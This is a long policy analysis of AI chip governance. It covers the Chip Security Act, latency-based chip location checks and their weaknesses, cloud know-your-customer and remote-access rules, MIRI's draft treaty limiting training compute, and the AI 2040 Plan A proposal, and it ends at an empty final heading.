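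Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make some foreign customers verify where their chips are. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the requirement applies to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to run an Nvidia program called Fleet Intelligence, and BIS will be able to use the results in audits. No law required these checks yet, though Congress was about to vote on one.

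### Which chips the Chip Security Act covers

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* lists the export-control categories the bill used to define those chips.

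Those categories are based mainly on speed, so they include some gaming cards. Commerce multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is in the controlled class, whatever its maker designed it for. An H100 scores about 15,800, but two of Nvidia's gaming cards also pass the limit, the RTX 4090 at about 5,300 and the RTX 5090 at about 6,700. The original bill would therefore have required location checks on exports of both cards.

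A later version leaves them out. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add the Act to the annual defense bill. It covers only products "designed or marketed" for data centers and requires Commerce to keep revising the definition to maintain that limit. It also exempts ordinary processors and network switches.

Commerce would have a year to write a rule under which every covered chip sent abroad has a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow someone to verify whether the chip has gone illegally to China or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter could satisfy the rule in several ways:

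- Inspectors visit the approved data center from time to time and count the chips.
- An American company that controls the chips abroad, or another company Commerce trusts, certifies that none are missing.
- A server checks each chip's location by sending it a signal, known as a ping.
- Commerce accepts some other method that gives it "significant confidence".

Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. The rule could require reports to BIS when a check fails or when someone appears to have tampered with the mechanism. Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and demand that information from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chip.

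The June text does not apply to chips inside the United States. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware or anything that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. The Act leaves the department's powers under other export laws unchanged, so this is not a ban on such requirements. In a second stage, Commerce must study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and may later require them on exported chips.

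As of December 8, 2026, Congress had not passed the Act but was close to doing so. Five days earlier, Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of the three. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Negotiators may have changed details of the June version.

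### How a ping limits a chip's location

GPS is no use for this purpose, because its signals are too weak to reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake. Location verification relies on the speed of light instead. A check works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
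3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of total delay allows for at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company has a license to use a chip in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. Hainan, the closest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from the server, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

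| Round-trip time | Chip is at most | Could it be in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km away | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km away | No |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km away | Possibly, or the network may be slow |

A fast reply is strong evidence because a smuggler can add delay but can't remove it. The random number prevents the smuggler from recording an answer in advance. Putting another computer next to the landmark server wouldn't help, because that computer doesn't have the key and would have to forward the number to the real chip in China. A radio link could shorten the delay, since radio waves travel through air about 50 percent faster than light travels through fiber. That would raise the limit to 150 km per millisecond, and the first two replies in the table would still rule out China.

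A slow reply proves much less about where the chip is, because indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip needs to sign its answer can all cause delays. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. If there is no reply, the chip could be in China, or it could be broken, switched off or in a warehouse. Huizenga's text therefore gives owners a reasonable time to fix a failed check before anyone reports it.

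A chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in two milliseconds could still be in China, because the border is less than 150 km away. Using more servers can narrow the area, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of reply time.

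The check locates a chip's key rather than the chip itself, so someone who extracted the key could put it in a different machine near the server and send the chip to China. If each chip has a separate key, a smuggler would have to do this thousands of times for a large shipment, unless a firmware flaw exposed all the keys in the same way. The check also can't show what a chip is computing or for whom, so chips in Malaysia pass even if a Chinese company is renting them over the internet.

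Under the June text, a smuggled chip would also keep working after it failed the check, so the check's value depends on what officials and sellers do next. They can refuse to supply the distributor again and look for other customers linked to it, but this would not affect a shell company that has already closed. The system should therefore work best against smugglers who need a steady supply from the same sellers.

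### What location checks would cost

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it.

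Other evidence supports Foster. Engineers have demonstrated ping checks on H100s using ordinary servers rented from Google. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They thought a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is little compared with the $1 billion in chips that the *Financial Times* traced.

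Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, also uses signal delay. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it combines delay measurements with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Its use by honest customers doesn't show how well the method would resist a smuggler. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

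### The backdoor objection

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the Act would create new weaknesses in American chips. It argues, as Nvidia has, that attackers can exploit any function a manufacturer adds for the government. A flaw in such a function would affect every customer, including American companies and US allies.

The dispute became international on July 31, 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions but published no evidence that the H20 had one. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches and argued against ever adding them, citing the failed Clipper chip.

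Supporters of the Act answer that location checks need neither. Transformer points out that a delay measurement doesn't give a chip's exact position or expose the data it is processing. Huizenga's text states that it doesn't direct Commerce to require any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and it orders a study of whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

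The supporters have the better case when the check is a simple ping. Unlike Clipper's keys, a ping gives nobody access to private data. An attacker who took over a landmark server would learn only roughly where some chips are. The chips can already sign statements about their identity for commercial customers, so the check adds little new code. That code could still contain a mistake, as Clipper's design did, so an independent review would be worthwhile before the code reaches millions of chips.

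The record of chips and users is a more attractive target. A thief would get a list of the large clusters of American-made AI chips abroad and their owners. Companies would not want competitors to see it, and a hostile government could use it to choose targets for spying or sabotage. BIS could reduce the danger by recording only each chip's country, but Huizenga's text lets Commerce record each chip's location and user.

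Tracking also has a commercial cost, even if it is secure. China's summons came when Congress had only proposed the checks, so it is good evidence that tracking can damage trust but poor evidence of a technical flaw. China also wants its own companies to use domestic chips, though, so it might have discouraged purchases from Nvidia anyway. Other governments that distrust tracked chips might buy from Huawei or another Chinese company. The June text lets Commerce waive the requirements if foreign competition makes them too damaging, but Commerce must first show Congress detailed figures.

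### Chips that limit what their owners can do

Location checks are among the mildest hardware-enabled mechanisms. Others would restrict how the owner uses the chip, and the backdoor objection to those is much more serious.

One idea is to limit how chips connect. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, described a version in 2024 in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A buyer could use the group for ordinary work but couldn't combine thousands of chips to train a frontier model. The method works without identifying what the chips are running, but it would also stop a buyer from building a large cluster for climate research.

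A second idea is workload classification, in which the chip records its activity and sends a signed report. It could count arithmetic operations, memory traffic and messages to other chips. Training a large model produces a recognizable pattern because thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results and continue in step. An ordinary training run should therefore be easy to spot, but a customer who wanted to hide one could change the timing, mix in other work or divide the job into parts, much as miners found ways around Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter.

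The strongest proposal is a renewable license, which RAND's researchers also described. The chip would perform a set amount of computing, then slow down or stop until it received a new signed license from the manufacturer or a regulator. A smuggled chip would eventually become useless even if it never connected to the internet. The chip would need a counter that its owner can't reset and resistance to physical tampering. Transformer reports that major changes to chip designs typically take two to three years, so this would take longer than a firmware update. It also would not help with chips already in use.

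Unlike location checks, licensing would let a regulator stop a developer from training a dangerous model, wherever the chips were, by refusing to renew its license. But the regulator could cut off a rival country's hospitals and banks in the same way. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licenses to anyone, and someone who blocked the renewals could shut down a data center. Nvidia warned about this kind of kill switch, and the reply that a ping reveals only location doesn't apply to licensing.

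A chip could require signatures from several countries before it stopped or started, so that no single government controlled it. This would make abuse harder but agreement slower. Two proposals for international control of AI would build on functions like these and register chips worldwide.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

A chip can stay in its approved location while a forbidden customer uses it from another country. To prevent this, the cloud company has to know who the customer is.

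In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have reported foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

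The reporting duty depended on the size of the job, but the identity checks had no minimum, so they would have covered a student abroad who rented one small server, even on a free trial. Companies would have had to ask Americans for information too, because they can't otherwise tell which customers are foreign. The identity checks were aimed at hackers as much as AI, since hackers often rent American servers to disguise where an attack comes from.

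The Commerce Department had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but the proposal stalled.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. One condition was that the Chinese buyer check its own customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. This arrangement is weak because the buyer does the checking. American officials can do little to inspect a Chinese data center, and the buyer's own government may press it to accept a customer that the United States would refuse.

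In November 2026 Commerce extended its controls to remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits on physical exports by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

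"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the same scale that puts an H100 at about 15,800. That equals about 760 H100s, so the rule doesn't affect someone who rents one chip. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that work together over a network, so a company might stay below it by renting from unconnected providers. The defense bill would put a license requirement for remote access into law.

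These rules are poorly suited to most AI safety concerns because they depend on where a company has its headquarters rather than what it is doing. They cover a Chinese weather service that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not a British company that trains a dangerous model on the same machines. Safety regulators could still reuse the method. Once a cloud company has to identify its largest customers, a government can add questions about what they are training.

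### What a cloud provider can see

How much a provider knows depends on what it sells. A company that hosts a finished model processes users' prompts, but one that rents out chips usually doesn't see them. The rental company knows the account holder, the payment method, the number and type of chips, how long they are used, how much power they draw and the amount of network traffic. Its contract often forbids it to look at the customer's files.

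Billing records are enough to estimate the size of a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40 percent of that. If a customer rents 20,000 of them, the calculation is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days. The provider can tell that a customer is approaching the threshold in Biden's order without reading the customer's data. But it can't be sure that the customer is training a single model, and it sees only part of the total if the customer also rents from another provider.

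A provider that controls the machines could technically also read their memory. Newer data-center chips can prevent this through confidential computing, which keeps the customer's data encrypted during processing. Banks and hospitals want this feature because it protects their records from dishonest employees of the cloud company, but it also prevents the provider from inspecting a criminal's model. The provider could still use billing and power data to check for large training runs, so confidential computing interferes much less with those checks than with searches for misuse.

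Small jobs are the hardest to judge. From the outside, the $200 retraining of Llama 2 Chat would look like any other short rental, and an open-weight model running a cyberattack from a rented server would be just as hard to notice. Identity checks might help police find the customer afterward, if the name was real, but they would rarely stop the attack. The checks would help only if they covered small customers, and that would burden students, hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

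### How close this comes to home computers

People who own only a phone, a laptop or a gaming PC would hardly notice the measures now in force or before Congress. The June version of the Chip Security Act exempts their hardware, and the remote-access rule applies only above a threshold of hundreds of data-center chips.

But the exemption for consumer hardware is only a few lines long, and the original bill didn't have it. Smuggling could create pressure to remove it. Workshops in China already rebuild RTX 4090s for use in AI servers, and tracking H100s more closely would make such cards more attractive. If Congress dropped the exemption, exported gaming cards would need location checks or audits. The Act would cover Americans' own computers only if Congress also dropped the clause that keeps it from applying inside the United States. The record of chip users could then become a list of private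 people and their home addresses.

Using pings to locate chips would work badly in homes. Data centers have fast, steady connections, but home broadband and Wi-Fi can easily add 20 milliseconds, enough delay that a card could be anywhere within 2,000 km. Many gaming PCs are switched off most of the day, some are never online, and there are too many for auditors to visit them all.

The larger problem is that location checks can detect almost no misuse within the United States. If a person in Ohio uses an open-weight model to plan an attack, the card is still where it is supposed to be. To stop that person, the card would have to detect what it was running or work only with a current license. Congress would have to mandate these stronger mechanisms, which Huizenga's text does not require even for data centers.

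## A proposed treaty to limit AI training and unmonitored chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would limit the use of computing power everywhere, including in the countries that signed, whereas American chip controls try to keep it away from particular countries.

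The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which the drafters think could take decades. They define superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect companies to build one before anyone knows how to control its goals.

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, monitor training and update the limits. Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

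The drafters acknowledge that governments aren't ready to sign, but interest has grown since they wrote the draft. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the US and UK that would ban superintelligent AI, and *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 2026) discusses new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. But the draft depends on binding everyone, and a company's commitment doesn't bind its rivals abroad.

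### Limits on training

The rules for a training run depend on its size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the data center |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Developers in the middle range would have to show inspectors their code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

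That limit is a hundredth of the notification threshold in President Biden's order. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but they couldn't train a new general-purpose model even as large as DeepSeek-V3. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international control. Of the four that give figures, this draft has the lowest limit, and the other three prohibit training only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

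Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also expect methods to improve before a treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would by then be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

### Sixteen chips outside monitored sites

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training if they don't know where the chips are. Each country would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are, but the chips in smaller clusters would usually have to move. Their owners would retain ownership and use the chips remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

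The limit is meant to make a prohibited run too slow to be practical. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed (989 trillion operations a second each) would manage:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about five years. The drafters estimate two years because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. A two-year wait would deter most private groups, but perhaps not a patient government.

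The rule on further training is easier to break. The same 16 chips would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or 73 days on the drafters' assumptions. Someone could download a strong open-weight model and train it past the limit on uninspected hardware. Officials would need an informant or a lucky search to find the illegal run.

Very few people own 16 H100s, so the drafters expect little effect on hobbyists. But their definition of an AI chip can include hardware made for other purposes, and chips in the same place are counted together. About 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards exceed the limit by the export-control score the draft uses. A gaming café or an animation studio with 40 of them would seem to need monitoring, even if it had never trained a model. The drafters leave the precise definition to an annex, which could exempt such businesses.

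### The search for existing chips

The search would start with the largest sites, because relatively few data centers hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the smallest covered clusters to take two years, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and move all covered clusters.

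Large data centers are easy to find from satellite images and their electricity use. The drafters suggest inspecting aluminum smelters too, in case someone has converted one into a secret data center. These methods would not find 16 H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find those, officials would rely on sales records, mandatory reports, payments to owners who give up their chips, and stings. Sales records have gaps. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

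The draft doesn't require countries to find or register individual chips. The drafters' timetable gives the date for registering a single H100 as "Never". Countries would only have to make reasonable efforts to notice when someone combined enough chips to pass the limit.

Secret government projects are a harder problem. A country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another country, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. As the draft stands, China and the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each veto inspections on their own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These sources might expose a large project.

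### Why the drafters would restrict research

Counting chips works only while dangerous training needs a lot of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and Gundlach and colleagues used a similar figure, a factor of 2.8. If that rate continued under the treaty, a fixed limit on chips would soon become ineffective.

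The table starts with the level of AI ability achievable with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins. It assumes 16-bit operations, 40 percent utilization and no improvement in chips.

| Years of threefold gains | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Largest cluster that would still take five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 5.3 H100s |
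| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.7 months | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.2 months | 0.6 H100s |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 23 days | 0.2 H100s |

An RTX 5090 gaming card is equivalent to about 0.42 H100s. To keep the original five-year delay, the treaty would have to cover a single one of these cards during the fourth year. Soon after the fourth year, the same training would take less than 10^22 FLOP and would no longer need approval.

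The drafters don't want to monitor people's computers. They doubt that governments could do it and call it "certainly not morally desirable." Instead, they propose to stop the research that would make home computers dangerous. Even if a ban only cut the yearly gain from threefold to 20 percent, the limit would take about 20 years to fall to a single RTX 5090, instead of a little over three.

The proposal gives two other reasons for restricting research. Progress sometimes comes in jumps that give inspectors no warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Someone might also invent a kind of AI that needs little computing, which the treaty's limits on chips would not stop.

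The treaty would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered groups of chips, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries would have to stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. According to the proposal, the ban might also have to cover consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Manufacturers might then not be allowed to design better computers, though people could still use the ones they owned as they liked.

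### Enforcing a ban on ideas

The drafters estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that perhaps a few hundred of them are essential to frontier models. Officials could interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. This would be a serious intrusion, but it would affect far fewer people than a rule for every gaming PC.

But useful ideas can come from outside that group. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the drafters think millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a small team working on a different kind of AI might need only ordinary hardware, which would make the team hard to detect.

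*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready to use, and Scher warns that some may prove undesirable. If the less intrusive methods failed, governments would have to either search more people's homes and computers or accept some violations of the ban.

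The case for the ban also depends on how fast methods would improve without it. Researchers estimated the threefold rate from years in which companies were running ever larger experiments. Under the treaty, any experiment above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, so progress might slow even if research stayed legal. But the rate could also be much higher. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the computing power needed to match an existing ability might fall 60-fold a year. After one year at that rate, the five-year run on 16 H100s would take a month.

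How long a limit on chips alone would last also depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs today. Scher and colleagues don't think that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous at present. If the dangerous level is 10^27 FLOP with current methods, sixteen H100s would need 5,000 years to reach it. That time would fall to six months in a little over two years if training became 60 times more efficient each year, or in more than eight years if it became three times more efficient each year. The drafters are therefore right that a limit on chips alone would eventually fail, but nobody can say whether it would last two years or ten.

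Even if the research ban worked perfectly, the treaty would still let factories make AI chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As the supply of computing grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries have enough reason to keep cooperating for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring and sharing safety research that each side can verify extends this to almost 32 months. These numbers come from one set of assumptions, but they are far short of the decades the drafters may need. The draft would let the Executive Council cap chip production, and Gan's result suggests that the council would have to do so early.

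The plan also depends on acting before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that if a finished model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. They don't think it is feasible to stop people from using open-weight models that are already public. Some of those models can now turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, so a limit on new training would come too late to prevent that kind of misuse.

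### Uranium and electricity

Supporters of chip controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already track and inspect. The Substack writer thedavidsj rejects the comparison in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. The writer reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls. The essay is about proposals to control the world's compute in general, not this draft treaty.

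In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity can power almost anything, but inspectors can check that a power plant isn't diverting uranium without knowing what its customers do with the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so an inspector has to find out something about what a chip is computing to learn whether someone is using it dangerously.

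The writer spent many months looking for a technical method that would block only the most dangerous uses and protect everyone else's privacy. The writer concluded that there probably isn't one, so strict controls on chips would intrude on "all people and industries". The writer still considers some export controls and know-your-customer rules justifiable, but argues that stricter controls bring greater costs and risks.

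The proposed treaty avoids part of this objection because it is mostly meant to separate training from inference, not good uses from bad ones. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. Inspectors could fit a data center with slow cables, which would let it answer customers' questions but not train a large model. They wouldn't have to read the questions to enforce this limit.

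But the method is crude. Like RAND's idea of limiting how chips connect, it would also block large scientific simulations, unless the technical body made an exception. The difference between training and inference is also shrinking, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time generating answers. The draft lists other checks, such as having inspectors rerun a sample of a data center's work to confirm that the operator described it honestly. The inspectors would need the customer's program and data, or a secure system that handled both without revealing them. The draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

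Most people own far less computing power than the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, so they would notice little except that AI stopped improving. The claim that controls would intrude on everyone is therefore too strong for the treaty as written, but it would become more accurate if the limit fell. Lowering the limit doesn't require a new treaty. The head of the technical body could cut it immediately in an emergency, and the change would become permanent if the United States and China agreed. The drafters already mention eight H100s as a possible next step.

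### The risk of authoritarian lock-in

The essay's larger objection is that whoever controls the world's computing would hold enormous power. A government could use the controls to entrench itself, which thedavidsj considers especially likely while many democracies are weakening. The result could be a permanent authoritarian society, which thedavidsj thinks might be worse than human extinction if it involved enough suffering. On this view, describing a pause as a short delay in exchange for safety leaves out one of the main dangers.

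Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They say the treaty would prevent that and give countries time to build better institutions. They also propose safeguards, including shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

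Shared control would protect the United States and China from each other, since either could veto the council's decisions. It would protect their own citizens much less. Each government would enforce the rules at home, and nothing in the draft would stop one from investigating a critic on the pretext of looking for hidden chips. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centers, so a government could keep large amounts of computing under less supervision than a university would face.

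Other countries would have even less protection. The council could amend the treaty without their votes, and a country that left would have to give up its large clusters and chip factories. Member countries could attack data centers anywhere, by hacking or with military force, if they had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. Under the draft, force is a last resort and the council must review each attack, but either of the council's two members could block a finding against itself.

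The drafters' reply assumes that somebody could build a superintelligence that follows orders, but their main argument is that nobody knows how to do that. If they are right about the technical problem, the likely result of a race is extinction, not a dictatorship run by a few executives. The reply is more persuasive for readers who expect companies to solve that problem, but on that view the risk of extinction is lower, and so is the benefit of the treaty. The reply also assumes that the first company would stay well ahead. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months. A gap that short would spread power more widely, unless AI began to improve itself so quickly that a few months were decisive.

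### How much depends on the chance of catastrophe

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the chance of extinction without the treaty and r the share of that risk the treaty would remove. Let q be the chance of permanent authoritarian rule that the treaty would add, after subtracting any it would prevent, and w how bad such rule would be compared with extinction. Leaving other costs aside, the treaty is worth having if:

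p × r > q × w

Suppose p is 10 percent, the treaty would halve it, and lock-in would be as bad as extinction. The treaty then passes the test if it adds less than 5 percentage points of lock-in risk. That limit falls to half a point if p is 1 percent and rises to 40 points if p is 80 percent. All three limits are halved for someone who considers lock-in twice as bad as extinction.

The drafters argue that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe should persuade readers who are less worried than they are. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. In a 2023 survey that the drafters cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. These are opinions about something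 that has never happened, so there are no past cases to check them against.

The drafters argue that societies don't accept a 10 percent risk of disaster from nuclear plants and shouldn't accept it from AI. This is a good reason to look for a remedy, but it doesn't show that this one would work. If a secret project defeated the treaty, r could be close to zero, and the new powers would remain. The two sides disagree about whether q is positive. The drafters think the treaty would reduce the risk of authoritarian rule overall. If they are right, it passes at any value of p. The essay's author thinks strict controls would probably add more risk than they removed. Neither side offers a way to measure q, so two readers who agree on p can reach opposite conclusions if only one of them trusts governments more than AI companies.

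The calculation also leaves out the harm of delaying medicines and other benefits that better general-purpose AI might bring. During a long pause, people would die who might have lived. Scher and colleagues accept that harm. Their position is easy to defend if the risk of extinction is 10 percent, but if the risk is 0.1 percent, the harm could be reason enough to reject a pause.

The two sides are closer on the early steps. MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips within their own borders, sharing some information and promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. Later they would warn each other before large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The first measures are not much more intrusive than the export controls and customer checks that thedavidsj accepts.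 Officials would also learn how well they can find chips, which would improve the estimate of r before anyone had to ban research.

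## AI 2040: Plan A, and the dispute over surveillance

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would let AI keep improving, but almost entirely in data centers that the United States and China both monitor. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would stop companies from training larger general-purpose models, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project's leader, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The plan is a year-by-year story with technical supplements, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The group thinks companies would otherwise build superintelligence in 2030, and the deal in the story delays that by ten years.

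Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text but isn't a listed co-author, has defended the plan at length. Another blogger, 1a3orn, argues that it would open most AI use to government inspection.

### What chip makers and data centers would have to do

The two countries don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Alexander describes the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

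1. Factories that make AI chips register with the government, accept inspections and sell only to licensed buyers. Buyers need permission to resell.
2. The two countries trace the chips already in use. The largest data centers are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The authors expect to find 98.5 percent of all chips.
3. Owners move the chips to registered data centers, which auditors from both countries can inspect.
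4. Software in the chips eventually lets either country halt their work at any time. Cruder off switches would do until the software was ready.
5. Data centers that train models publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

The governments would also limit how capable models could be and raise that limit together. In the story, they stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and use those models for safety research.

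The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends that leading companies publish nearly all their research immediately, including code and training methods, but keep model weights and much of the training data secret. To make stealing a model harder, training would take place in separate research centers that could send out only about 1 megabyte of data a second. At that rate, a file the size of Kimi K3 could still be sent out in 18 days. The centers would also copy everything they sent out to a public database, where outsiders could look for hidden weights.

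The off switch has the same dangers as RAND's renewable chip license, on a larger scale. Under the plan's limits, the United States could have the equivalent of 5 billion H100s in 2032, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, and much of the economy would depend on them. If one country halted the other's chips, the other could do the same in return. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that happens. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban the technique. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until both countries ban it.

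One of the plan's authors replied that even a deal without such procedures would be better than no deal. MIRI's draft has the opposite weakness, because its council can act only if both countries agree.

### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

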